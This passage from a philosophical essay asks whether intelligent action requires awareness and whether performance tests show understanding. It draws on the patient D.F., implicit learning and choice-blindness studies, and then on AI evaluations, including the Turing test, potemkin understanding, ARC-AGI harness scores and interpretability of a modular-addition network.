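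Even a clear success would not mean that pigeons have what psychologists call insight in humans. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, argues that researchers on animal insight and human insight are studying different things. Researchers usually identify human insight by asking people whether they had an "aha" experience, and they can't ask pigeons. Shupe suggests reinterpreting much of the animal research as research on means-end reasoning. Means-end reasoning is also more useful to ask about here, because Ann needn't have an "aha" experience when she turns towards the footbridge.

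A defender of the dispositional analysis can point out that it took further behaviour to show that the pigeons had learned only a routine. Cook and Fowler needed only to ask what the birds would do if there were two boxes, as Ryle would have. But they chose a second box that the birds could not stand on, rather than one that was merely larger or a different colour, because they had asked what would matter to a bird that saw the box as a way of reaching the banana.

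## Can people act intelligently without being aware of what they are doing?

Unlike pigeons, people can tell an experimenter what they were aware of, so the experimenter can compare their answers with what they did and look for cases where they acted intelligently without being aware of what they were doing. If there are such cases, awareness can't be part of what acting intelligently is. But "awareness" might mean a conscious thought accompanying the act, standing knowledge of the relevant facts, Anscombe's practical knowledge, or the ability to explain oneself. A case that rules out one of these may not rule out the others.

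### The woman who could post a card

In 1988, a woman whom researchers call D.F. nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (2014) that she could still see colours and textures afterwards, but she couldn't recognise her husband by sight or tell a square block of wood from an oblong one.

Researchers showed her a slot in an upright disc, which they could turn to any angle. According to *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, her attempts to report the slot's angle bore little or no relation to it. Yet when they asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot, her hand began turning the right way as soon as she started to reach. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, confirmed that she could guide her hand accurately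 towards objects whose shape and size she couldn't perceive. She couldn't show the width of a block by holding her finger and thumb apart, but when she reached out to pick it up, they opened to suit its width.

Goodale and Milner (2006), in *One brain*, explain this by distinguishing two pathways in the brain, one that provides conscious visual experience and one that guides movement from moment to moment. The poisoning had badly damaged the first. They conclude that D.F. guided her movements using "visual cues of which she seemed completely unaware".

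Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, tested D.F. again when she was 57. She posted a card through a slot in four blocks of 32 trials, which differed in how much she could see. In the hardest block, special glasses blocked her view from three seconds before she moved until she had finished. She always got the card through, as did ten healthy women of about her age. The card could fit even if its angle was off by nearly 15 degrees, so its angle 2 centimetres before it reached the slot is more informative than whether it went in. Her errors at that point were no different from the other women's. But when she had to hold the card beside the slot and match the slot's angle, her average error was about 14 standard deviations worse than theirs.

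Whitwell and colleagues describe a comparison of D.F.'s original results with those of 20 new volunteers. Her posting was slightly but significantly worse than normal, though the gap between what she could do and what she could report was still much larger than anyone else's.

D.F. therefore had no accompanying thought about the slot's angle, and she couldn't have explained how she chose the card's angle. She also seems to have lacked the standing knowledge that the slot was, say, halfway between upright and flat. If this is right, people can act successfully on information they don't know they have.

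### Was she really unaware of what guided her hand?

One objection to this conclusion comes from *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF When Haptic Feedback is Withdrawn* (Schenk, 2012), in which D.F. reached for objects that she saw in a mirror. When there was nothing behind the mirror to touch, her grip no longer matched the width of the object. Schenk suggested that she normally made up for her poor sight by feeling whether each grasp had worked and adjusting the next one.

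Whitwell and colleagues repeated the experiment with an object behind the mirror that always had the same width, whatever D.F. saw. She couldn't learn from touching it whether she had opened her hand by the right amount, but her grip still matched the width she saw. The researchers think that people who close their fingers on empty space are only pretending to grasp, and that pretending requires conscious perception of the object. This is a good answer to Schenk. It also explains why, in earlier tests, D.F. couldn't show how she would pick up an object that the experimenters had taken away two seconds before, although she could post a card after three seconds in the dark.

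The second objection is more serious for the philosophical argument. Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation*, ask whether posting a card uses the slot's angle at all. Someone who only keeps the card's edges clear of the slot's edges will end up holding the card at roughly the right angle. To test this, they used the well-known fact that healthy people judge upright and level lines more accurately than slanted ones. Their volunteers showed this bias when they matched the slot's angle but not when they posted the card, even after a one-second delay. Their posting errors depended more on how far they had to turn the hand and how comfortable the turn was.

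So the researchers may have asked D.F. about something that her hand wasn't using. According to *Sharing the World*, Schenk had found that she could say which of two dots was nearer to her finger, but had trouble saying which was nearer to a cross. She may therefore have been aware of roughly where the edges of the slot were in relation to her hand. This explanation works less well for the blocks, because she used the same finger and thumb to show their width and to pick them up, but only did well at picking them up. On this evidence, the grasping experiment is a better example of action without awareness than the more famous posting experiment.

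### What D.F. did know

Even if D.F. was unaware of everything that guided her wrist, she knew that she was posting a card. She was doing it on purpose, because somebody had asked her to, and she could have said so. She was like Anscombe's man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's. Similarly, when most of us unlock a door, we know that we are turning the key but not through how many degrees.

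The turning of her wrist also may not have been intelligent in its own right. *The Nature and Limits of Orientation and Pattern Processing Supporting Visuomotor Control* reports that when D.F. had to fit a T-shaped object into a T-shaped hole, she succeeded on about half of the trials and on the others nearly always held it at right angles to the correct position. Her hand seems to have been following a single line in the figure. That is more like Bennett's homing missile, which steers by one angle, than like Ann finding her way to the station.

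D.F. also has trouble when a grasp has to suit a purpose. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* notes that she picks things up skilfully but often not by the part she would need to hold to use them. We take a hammer by the handle because we see that it is a hammer and what it is for. D.F. can't see this, and her ability to fit her grip to an object's shape doesn't make up for it. She is only one patient, with damage in several parts of her brain, but her difficulty is what we should expect if fitting a movement to a shape can happen without awareness and fitting it to an aim can't.

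### Learning rules that nobody can state

In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), the American psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters generated from rules about which letters could follow which. He did not tell them that there were rules until they had finished memorising. He then asked them to sort new strings into those that obeyed the rules and those that broke them. They got 79 per cent right, where guessing would have given 50 per cent, but could say very little about what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had learned the structure of the strings unconsciously.

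Other psychologists doubt this. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, found that people who had studied only pairs of letters sorted the strings about as well as people who had studied whole strings. So Reber's participants may only have noticed that some pairs were familiar, and they could have been conscious of that. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A Case of Syntactical Learning and Judgment*, had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and found that the marked parts were enough to account for their success. Reber's side replied that people who are required to mark part of a string will do so whether or not that part guided their judgment.

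A more direct method is to ask people after each answer whether they were guessing. Dienes, Altmann and colleagues (1995), in *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically*, found that people did better than chance even when they believed they were guessing. So people in these experiments probably know some fragments consciously and also rely on a feeling of familiarity that they can't trace to its source. This counts against requiring the ability to explain, and against requiring standing knowledge if the agent must know she has it.

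Everyone in the experiments still had practical knowledge of what they were doing, because they knew that they were sorting strings. Dienes and colleagues also taught people two sets of rules and found that they could apply whichever set they were asked to use. These people used any unconscious knowledge they had for an aim they were conscious of.

It is also unclear whether sorting strings this way shows understanding. Someone who accepts a new string because it feels right has passed a transfer test, but she can't see why the string is right. In that respect she is more like Ben than Ann. A defender of the dispositional analysis can call this intelligence without awareness, and a critic can reply that she succeeds without understanding what she is doing. The critic has the better case if the question is whether she understands the rules. But she has certainly learned something that Ben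 couldn't have got from his sheet, since nobody wrote out the answers for her.

### Being wrong about one's own reasons

If people often misreport why they acted, their answers to Anscombe's question "Why?" may be poor evidence of what they knew. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that we have little or no direct access to the processes behind our judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned the pair's position, and virtually all denied that it could have had any effect.

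Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, think the shoppers may have been right that they chose by apparent quality. People usually look along a row from left to right. If they compare each pair with the best so far and switch to the new one unless it seems worse, they will tend to choose one on the right. Position then matters only because it sets the order in which they look. This seems a fair criticism, although the shoppers were still unaware of something important about how they chose.

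Norman Maier's 1931 problem, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, is more useful here because it has a clever solution. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. Fewer than a third said that his hint had helped them. One of them, a psychology professor, told him that the idea had come with images of monkeys swinging from trees.

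The professor was probably wrong about where his idea came from, but he knew what he was doing with the weight and why it would work. In Anscombe's terms, Maier's hint was a cause of the solution but not anyone's reason for it. People tied on the weight because a swinging cord would come within reach, and nobody who solved the problem was mistaken about that. So the experiment shows that people can act intelligently without knowing how they got the idea, which is a much weaker claim than that they can act intelligently without knowing the purpose of what they are doing.

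Choice blindness looks more damaging, because people give reasons for a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three of the fifteen trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected photograph had, such as earrings.

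These explanations can't have been true, because someone who pointed to a woman without earrings didn't point to her because of her earrings. The experiment therefore shows that a fluent, sincere explanation needn't report the speaker's reason. This makes the ability to explain a doubtful test of awareness, as well as a doubtful requirement for intelligence. People may do better with help. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (Petitmengin and colleagues, 2013), an interviewer guided people back through the moment of choosing, and they noticed about 80 per cent of the swaps.

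Little is also at stake when people choose between two faces or between identical stockings. They may have no particular reason for their choice, as Anscombe allowed, and may then make one up when asked. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people will be right about the causes of their behaviour when those causes are obvious and plausible. If Ann says that she turned left because Mill Lane was closed, we can check this by opening Mill Lane and seeing whether she still turns left. She would probably be right, but these experiments show that we can't treat her word as final.

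### Do experts think about what they are doing?

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that experts, when things are going well, respond to a situation without thinking about what they are doing. His favourite example was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player for the New York Yankees who began to miss easy throws to first base when he had time to think about them, though he could still make difficult ones in a hurry. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

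Kaplan can hardly have reasoned through the game in words. But his opponent was already the weaker player, so Kaplan may have been playing below his usual standard, and the skill used at five seconds a move may not be typical of chess skill in general. In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players several minutes to choose a move while thinking aloud. Both strong and weaker players ended up with better moves than the first ones they mentioned.

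In sport, the evidence for Dreyfus's side comes mainly from experiments that redirect people's attention. Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002), in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, had footballers dribble a ball round a line of cones. In one condition, they listened for a particular word, which drew their attention away from their feet. In the other, whenever they heard a tone, they reported which side of the foot had just touched the ball. Experienced players using their right foot were slower when they attended to the foot. Novices were slower when they listened for the word, and so were experienced players using their weaker left foot.

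The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about what they are doing and perform well, sometimes because of it. She objects to the experiment in which footballers had to keep track of which side of the foot last touched the ball. Footballers do not normally do this, she says, so the task may distract experts from what they would otherwise attend to, such as where they are going. Her objection seems right, because the experiment shows that one kind of attention to detail harms practised movements but is little evidence about attention to the aim. However, much of Montero's own evidence comes from performers' reports about themselves, and people can be wrong about their own mental processes.

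The dispute is chiefly about whether thoughts accompany expert action, and both sides may be partly right. Some experts think as they play and others don't, and the same player may do both in one match. Dreyfus sometimes went further and suggested that an absorbed expert isn't acting for reasons at all, which would also count against the expert having practical knowledge. Kaplan's case doesn't support this suggestion, because Kaplan knew throughout that he was playing chess and trying to win, and presumably he could have said afterwards that he moved his bishop to save it.

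### Habits and aims

Huffermann objects to Ryle's claim that each exercise of a habit is a copy of the ones before it, arguing that nobody ever repeats an action exactly. In 1930 the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein recorded professional blacksmiths striking a chisel. The hammer followed much the same path every time, but the men's joint angles varied a great deal from stroke to stroke. Later studies found similar variation in other tasks, even after long practice. Huffermann also points out that even a habitual smoker doesn't light up at a funeral. He concludes that habits adapt to circumstances just as skills do, and that both are forms of intelligence.

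The blacksmiths show that "copy" can't mean an exact copy of a movement. But if small variations in how the joints move were enough to make an action intelligent, Ben would be acting intelligently whenever he shortened his stride to avoid a puddle, and Ryle's distinction between the mountaineer and the man on the pavement would disappear. The smoker is a better example because he takes account of something that matters.

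Many psychologists define habit differently, as a learned response to a familiar setting that doesn't depend on what the person currently wants. We can test for habit in this sense by making the usual result worthless and seeing whether the person carries on. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave cinema-goers popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they didn't like it. In a meeting room, or when they had to eat with their non-dominant hand, they ate less of the stale popcorn.

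These people knew they were eating popcorn, but there was no longer much point in eating it. The same is true of Ann when she sets off for the station instead of the dentist. Nobody would call either performance intelligent, and the natural explanation is that neither serves any aim the person currently has. Such habits therefore support the critic who thinks that acting intelligently requires some grasp of what the action is for.

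Habits that don't respond to what we want may also be rarer than the definition suggests. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried in five experiments to create such habits in the laboratory by giving people extra practice, and failed each time. If most of what we call habit remains sensitive to what we want, Huffermann is right that Ryle drew the line between habit and intelligent action in the wrong place, though not because people's joints vary.

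People who pursued an aim intelligently without knowing they had it would refute the claim that an intelligent agent must grasp her aim. Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001), in *The Automated Will*, believed they had found such people. They gave participants a word puzzle containing words such as "succeed" and "strive", and reported that these participants then did better on further puzzles without realising that anything had made them try harder. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, looked for the same effect twice and didn't find it. Even if the effect is real, Bargh's participants knew they were looking for words and were unaware only of why they were so keen to find them.

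## Can performance tests show that an AI system understands?

Engineers now give AI systems many of the exams that people take. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its makers set these by training it to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Someone who says that a model understands economics because it passed an economics exam could mean either that passing such tests is all there is to understanding economics, or that understanding is something more and passing is evidence of it.

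The first claim can't be true of any test that someone could give, because Ben could memorise the answers. A defender of the dispositional analysis will say that understanding is the ability to answer every suitable question, including the ones nobody asks. On that view an exam only samples the ability, so its result is evidence of understanding. Block's lookup table was an argument against even this version of the analysis. For AI systems, the practical question is how good the evidence is.

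That depends on how likely a system is to pass without understanding:

odds that it understands, after a pass = odds before × P(pass if it understands) / P(pass if it doesn't)

Suppose nine in ten candidates who understand a subject pass the exam, but only one in ten of the others do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a candidate understands the subject by nine. If eight in ten of the others would pass, it multiplies those odds by only 9/8. Examiners know from long experience how people who don't understand a subject tend to do. They have no such experience of a model whose training text probably included thousands of old exam papers with answers, so a pass that is good evidence of a pupil's understanding can be poor evidence of a model's.

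### A five-minute conversation

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's test in close to its original form and reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their judges were students in San Diego and people recruited online. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who uses internet slang. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was picked 56 per cent of the time. Judges picked Weizenbaum's 1960s imitation psychiatrist 23 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without the instructions, 21 per cent.

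By Shieber's figures, a machine that relied on stored conversations would have room only for conversations of about a minute, so GPT-4.5 is very unlikely to have been a table of the kind Block imagined. But we can learn little about understanding from the result. A machine indistinguishable from a person would win half the time. GPT-4.5 won nearly three times in four, so a human being who understood the conversation perfectly well usually lost, and the judges can't have been picking out the partner who understood more.

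Without the instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of the time. The instructions changed its manner, but they are unlikely to have doubled its understanding. The results for Weizenbaum's program also show how often a machine can win without understanding anything. To get better evidence, a judge would have to choose questions as carefully as Wertheimer chose his parallelograms.

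### Defining a word and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why short exams work for people. Someone who understands what a haiku is could tell whether any given poem is one, and we can't test her on every poem. But people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake every time, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal it.

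They state this formally. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). There is one correct interpretation, f\*, and a set F_h of all the interpretations that human beings might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

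So a person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have interpreted the concept correctly. But a language model might have an interpretation outside F_h. For example, it could judge haikus correctly except when they mention autumn. No teacher would think to test for that, because no pupil has ever made the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the sham villages of the legend, when it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept.

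In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it supplied one that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They used a definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Whenever a model had done so, the researchers asked it to say whether something was an example of the concept, to produce an example that met certain conditions, and to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The potemkin rate measures how often a model then went wrong:

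| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the error rate for classifying so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. The overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The other two columns show error rates without this adjustment.

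Ryle describes a boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't make the moves. A defender of the dispositional analysis can treat a model that defines a sonnet but can't write one as a similar case. So the finding doesn't favour critics of the analysis, because only further behaviour showed that the model's correct definitions were misleading.

Mancoridis and colleagues' comparison with humans is weak. They give examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how people do on the same tasks, some of which were hard. For the psychological biases, experts labelled posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a person who understands the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with the expert about whether a post commits it. The formal definition also makes no allowance for slips. A single wrong answer anywhere makes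 f different from f\*, so a poet who once miscounted her syllables would not have the correct interpretation of "haiku", although we would normally call her mistake a slip.

Another objection is that defining a concept was never enough to show that someone understands it. We might want to see a pupil use the quadratic formula a few times before we believed that she understood it. When the researchers required some correct classifications as well as the definition, models that met this higher standard did only slightly better on ten further questions. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a quirk of definitions.

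They also tested whether the models were at least consistent in their mistakes. After a model had tried to write, say, a slant rhyme, the researchers asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was one. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, the average score was 0.22. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of concepts is incoherent. But Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o scored 0.61 and 0.64, while the other seven models in this test all scored 0.19 or lower, and o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03. Incoherence therefore looks more like a serious fault in two models than a general feature of the technology.

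These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so their rates may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found a similar weakness in tests of whether a program can tell whom a pronoun refers to, such as "he" in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". Language models did well on the standard tests, but they often failed after slight changes to the context that a person would be expected to handle.

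Mancoridis and colleagues say that keystones are a valid test of language models if models can misinterpret a concept only in the ways that people can. This condition is stricter than necessary. A test is good enough if any model that misunderstands the concept would fail it, even if the model misunderstands it in a way that no person would. To design such a test, we would have to know what a model is likely to get wrong. When Visalberghi and Limongelli moved the trap, for example, they knew which rule their capuchin might be following.

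### Games without instructions

Another approach is to set problems that nobody could have prepared for. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a collection of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. Every puzzle has its own rule, so learning the answers to old puzzles doesn't help, although practice at finding such rules might.

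People find the ARC-AGI puzzles fairly easy, but language models did badly at them for years. Critics took this to show that models only combine templates picked up in training. That argument is now out of date for ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on it (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026).

The Foundation had by then released ARC-AGI-3, which is more like a set of small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. This comes closer to Ann's situation than a written exam does, because the player has to discover which of its actions have any effect. People could solve every game. According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best score by a leading AI model at the release was 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16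 per cent in July. In September, the Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The two scores came from different *harnesses*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. It composes the text the model receives, carries out the actions the model chooses, and keeps track of what has happened so far. The 62.7 per cent came from the Foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and is the one to use for comparing them. The 99.9 per cent came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model during a long task.

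The 37-point gap makes it doubtful that the test measures a property of the model alone. Suppose Ann had to find her way through a strange town but forgot each street a few minutes after leaving it. She would do badly, and much better with a notebook, but we would still say that she was the one working out where to go. If OpenAI's features work like a notebook, the lower score underestimates what GPT-6 Astra can work out.

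But a harness could do more than a notebook does. It could sort the model's observations into useful kinds, or prompt the model to try each control in turn, and this would be part of the work of solving the game. Researchers could test how much the harness contributes by swapping the parts. If a much weaker model also scored close to 100 per cent with the same harness, the harness would deserve much of the credit. If GPT-6 Astra did equally well with another company's way of storing notes, much of the credit would belong to the model. Until somebody runs these tests, it is safer to credit the score to the model and harness together. Defenders of the systems reply to Searle likewise credit the understanding of Chinese to the man and the book together.

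The rise from 0.50 per cent in six months also needs explaining. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, warn that once a test becomes influential, developers optimise their systems for it, directly or indirectly, and it may end up measuring familiarity with the test. The Foundation largely keeps developers from seeing the games it scores on, so the systems probably didn't memorise solutions. It is more likely that they practised on similar games. But a system could learn from such practice something like "try each control, see what changes, and work out what the changes lead to". A sceptic who calls this a learned routine is using the term so broadly that it also covers what a sensible person does with a new game.

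I think the best scores are good evidence that these systems can find out what works in an unfamiliar setting and act on it. They are much weaker evidence of how the systems do this, so researchers have to examine the systems' internal workings to find out.

### Three levels of understanding

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks. They can read every number in a network, change any of them, and run it again, which nobody can do to a brain. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) organise the results around the idea that understanding consists in seeing connections. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism.

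*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can be presented. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input names it, describes it in another language or includes a photograph of it. When they set this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. So the pattern affects what the model produces, rather than merely accompanying mentions of the bridge.

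*State-of-the-world understanding* connects such concepts into facts and keeps those facts up to date. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, where one move can flip many discs. Its training included neither the board nor the rules, yet it almost always produced legal moves, even in the quarter of possible games that researchers had kept out of its training. The researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity so that one disc changed colour, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

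*Principled understanding* connects many facts by a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's best example is a network that learned to add on a clock face.

### How a network learned to add on a clock

On a clock with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network to do this kind of sum on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers gave the network some of them with the answers and kept the rest for testing.

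At first the network memorised. It soon got every training sum right and did badly on the others, as Ben would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the sums it had never encountered rose to nearly 100 per cent. By examining the weights, the researchers worked out the method that it had arrived at:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that says how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
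2. It combines the angles A and B of the two numbers by the rules that schoolchildren learn in trigonometry:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Going past a full circle brings it back to the start, so it never needs to subtract 113. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. It does all this for five different values of k, adds up each answer's scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

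The last step is necessary because a cosine is nearly flat at its peak, so wrong answers next to the right one score almost as well. Larger values of k separate the neighbours but give high scores to other answers farther away. We can see how the scores combine for 55 + 71 by taking 1, 2 and 20 as values of k:

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
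| 14 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 2.44 |
| 30 | 0.586 | −0.314 | 0.998 | 1.27 |
| 70 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.85 |

Each wrong answer does well on at least one circle, but only 13 does well on all of them.

The researchers checked that the network relied on this method by disabling the parts that carried it out and testing what was left, then disabling everything else and testing the method alone. They did this at several stages of training and found that the method had begun to form while the network still relied on memorised answers. The network's test score rose sharply later, as the memorised answers disappeared. They disappeared because training penalised large weights, and storing many separate answers incurred a large penalty.

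Ann and the completed Ben had to differ only in what would happen if someone tampered with their memories. We can only speculate about such tampering in people, but researchers carry it out on networks. Disabling part of the clock method disrupts a great many sums, while erasing one memorised answer disrupts only one. So we can distinguish isolated routines from a general method in the same network at different times.

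Whether the network *understands* addition is less clear. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, since it unifies many facts under one principle and can handle new cases. This seems right on their definition. But the network doesn't use its answers for anything, and can't apply them to clocks or anything else. Anyone who denies that the route-finding program in a car understands the town will probably deny that this network understands addition.

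### One method or many?

The large models that people use are messier. Beckmann and Queloz report studies of how such models do addition. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism to estimate that the answer is around 92 and others to work out that it ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together they give the correct answer. The model never carries a digit the way children learn to. Some researchers call such a collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

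I don't think a bag of heuristics amounts to the isolated routines on Ben's sheet just because it contains many mechanisms. The school method of column addition uses 200 stored entries, and nobody thinks worse of it for that. Ben's lines were a poor substitute for understanding because each worked in one situation and had no bearing on the rest. The mechanism for final digits, by contrast, plays a part in every sum, and if researchers disabled it, the model would presumably make mistakes throughout its arithmetic.

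A better question is how much of a model's success depends on parts that it reuses. Jack Merullo and colleagues measured something close to this by estimating how much a model's average error would rise if they slightly changed a given part of its weights. The average rises a lot if the part contributes to many different tasks, but barely moves if the part matters only in a few special cases, because most of the cases being averaged are unaffected. When they removed parts of the second sort, the model largely lost its ability to recite passages word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason. So one model can contain both something like Ben's sheet and something more like Ann's map, and we can test Bennett's suggestion that an agent's responses should have overlapping routes inside it.

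Beckmann and Queloz are more pessimistic about what broad success can show, because models use a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Othello-GPT has a model of the board, but near the end of a game it seems to rely on it less and fall back on shortcuts. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are silly. Beckmann and Queloz compare such a model to a huge committee of very uneven experts who work mostly alone, and say that broad success can't show whether the competent members or the others produced it.

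People also use rules of thumb, and reject valid arguments with silly premises. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, but reply that people can notice when a rule of thumb is misleading them and follow a principle instead. People at their best do this, but Luchins's participants did so only when he warned them not to be blind, and many of them not even then. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also check and correct a first attempt, so people and models may differ only in degree. Still, the committee is a useful picture of what a single right answer doesn't establish. It explains how a model could define a sonnet perfectly and then fail to write one, since the mechanism that produces the definition needn't be the one that produces the rhymes.

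### Do these systems have beliefs?

Some philosophers think the details of the machinery matter much less than this. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask what the main theories of belief and desire imply about language agents, which are language models inside a program that lets them observe, remember and plan. Robert Stalnaker's dispositional theory defines belief and desire in terms of each other, the circularity Chisholm and Geach objected to, but it applies both definitions at once to the whole pattern of an agent's behaviour.

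Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their example from Smallville, a simulated village that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each villager was a program that kept a diary of its observations in English and used GPT-3.5 to pick out what mattered in it and plan the day. The researchers wrote in one villager's description that it wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. That villager then went round the village inviting the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and changed its plans to suit them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that these conversations have little in common except the party. They conclude that on any viable theory of this sort, language agents have beliefs and desires.

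Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory is stricter. He holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise on finding out that you were wrong. If a language agent has no experiences, it is at best a borderline believer on his view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see no good reason for this requirement. They argue that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. That seems plausible, though perhaps only because we would expect aliens who had crossed space to be conscious.

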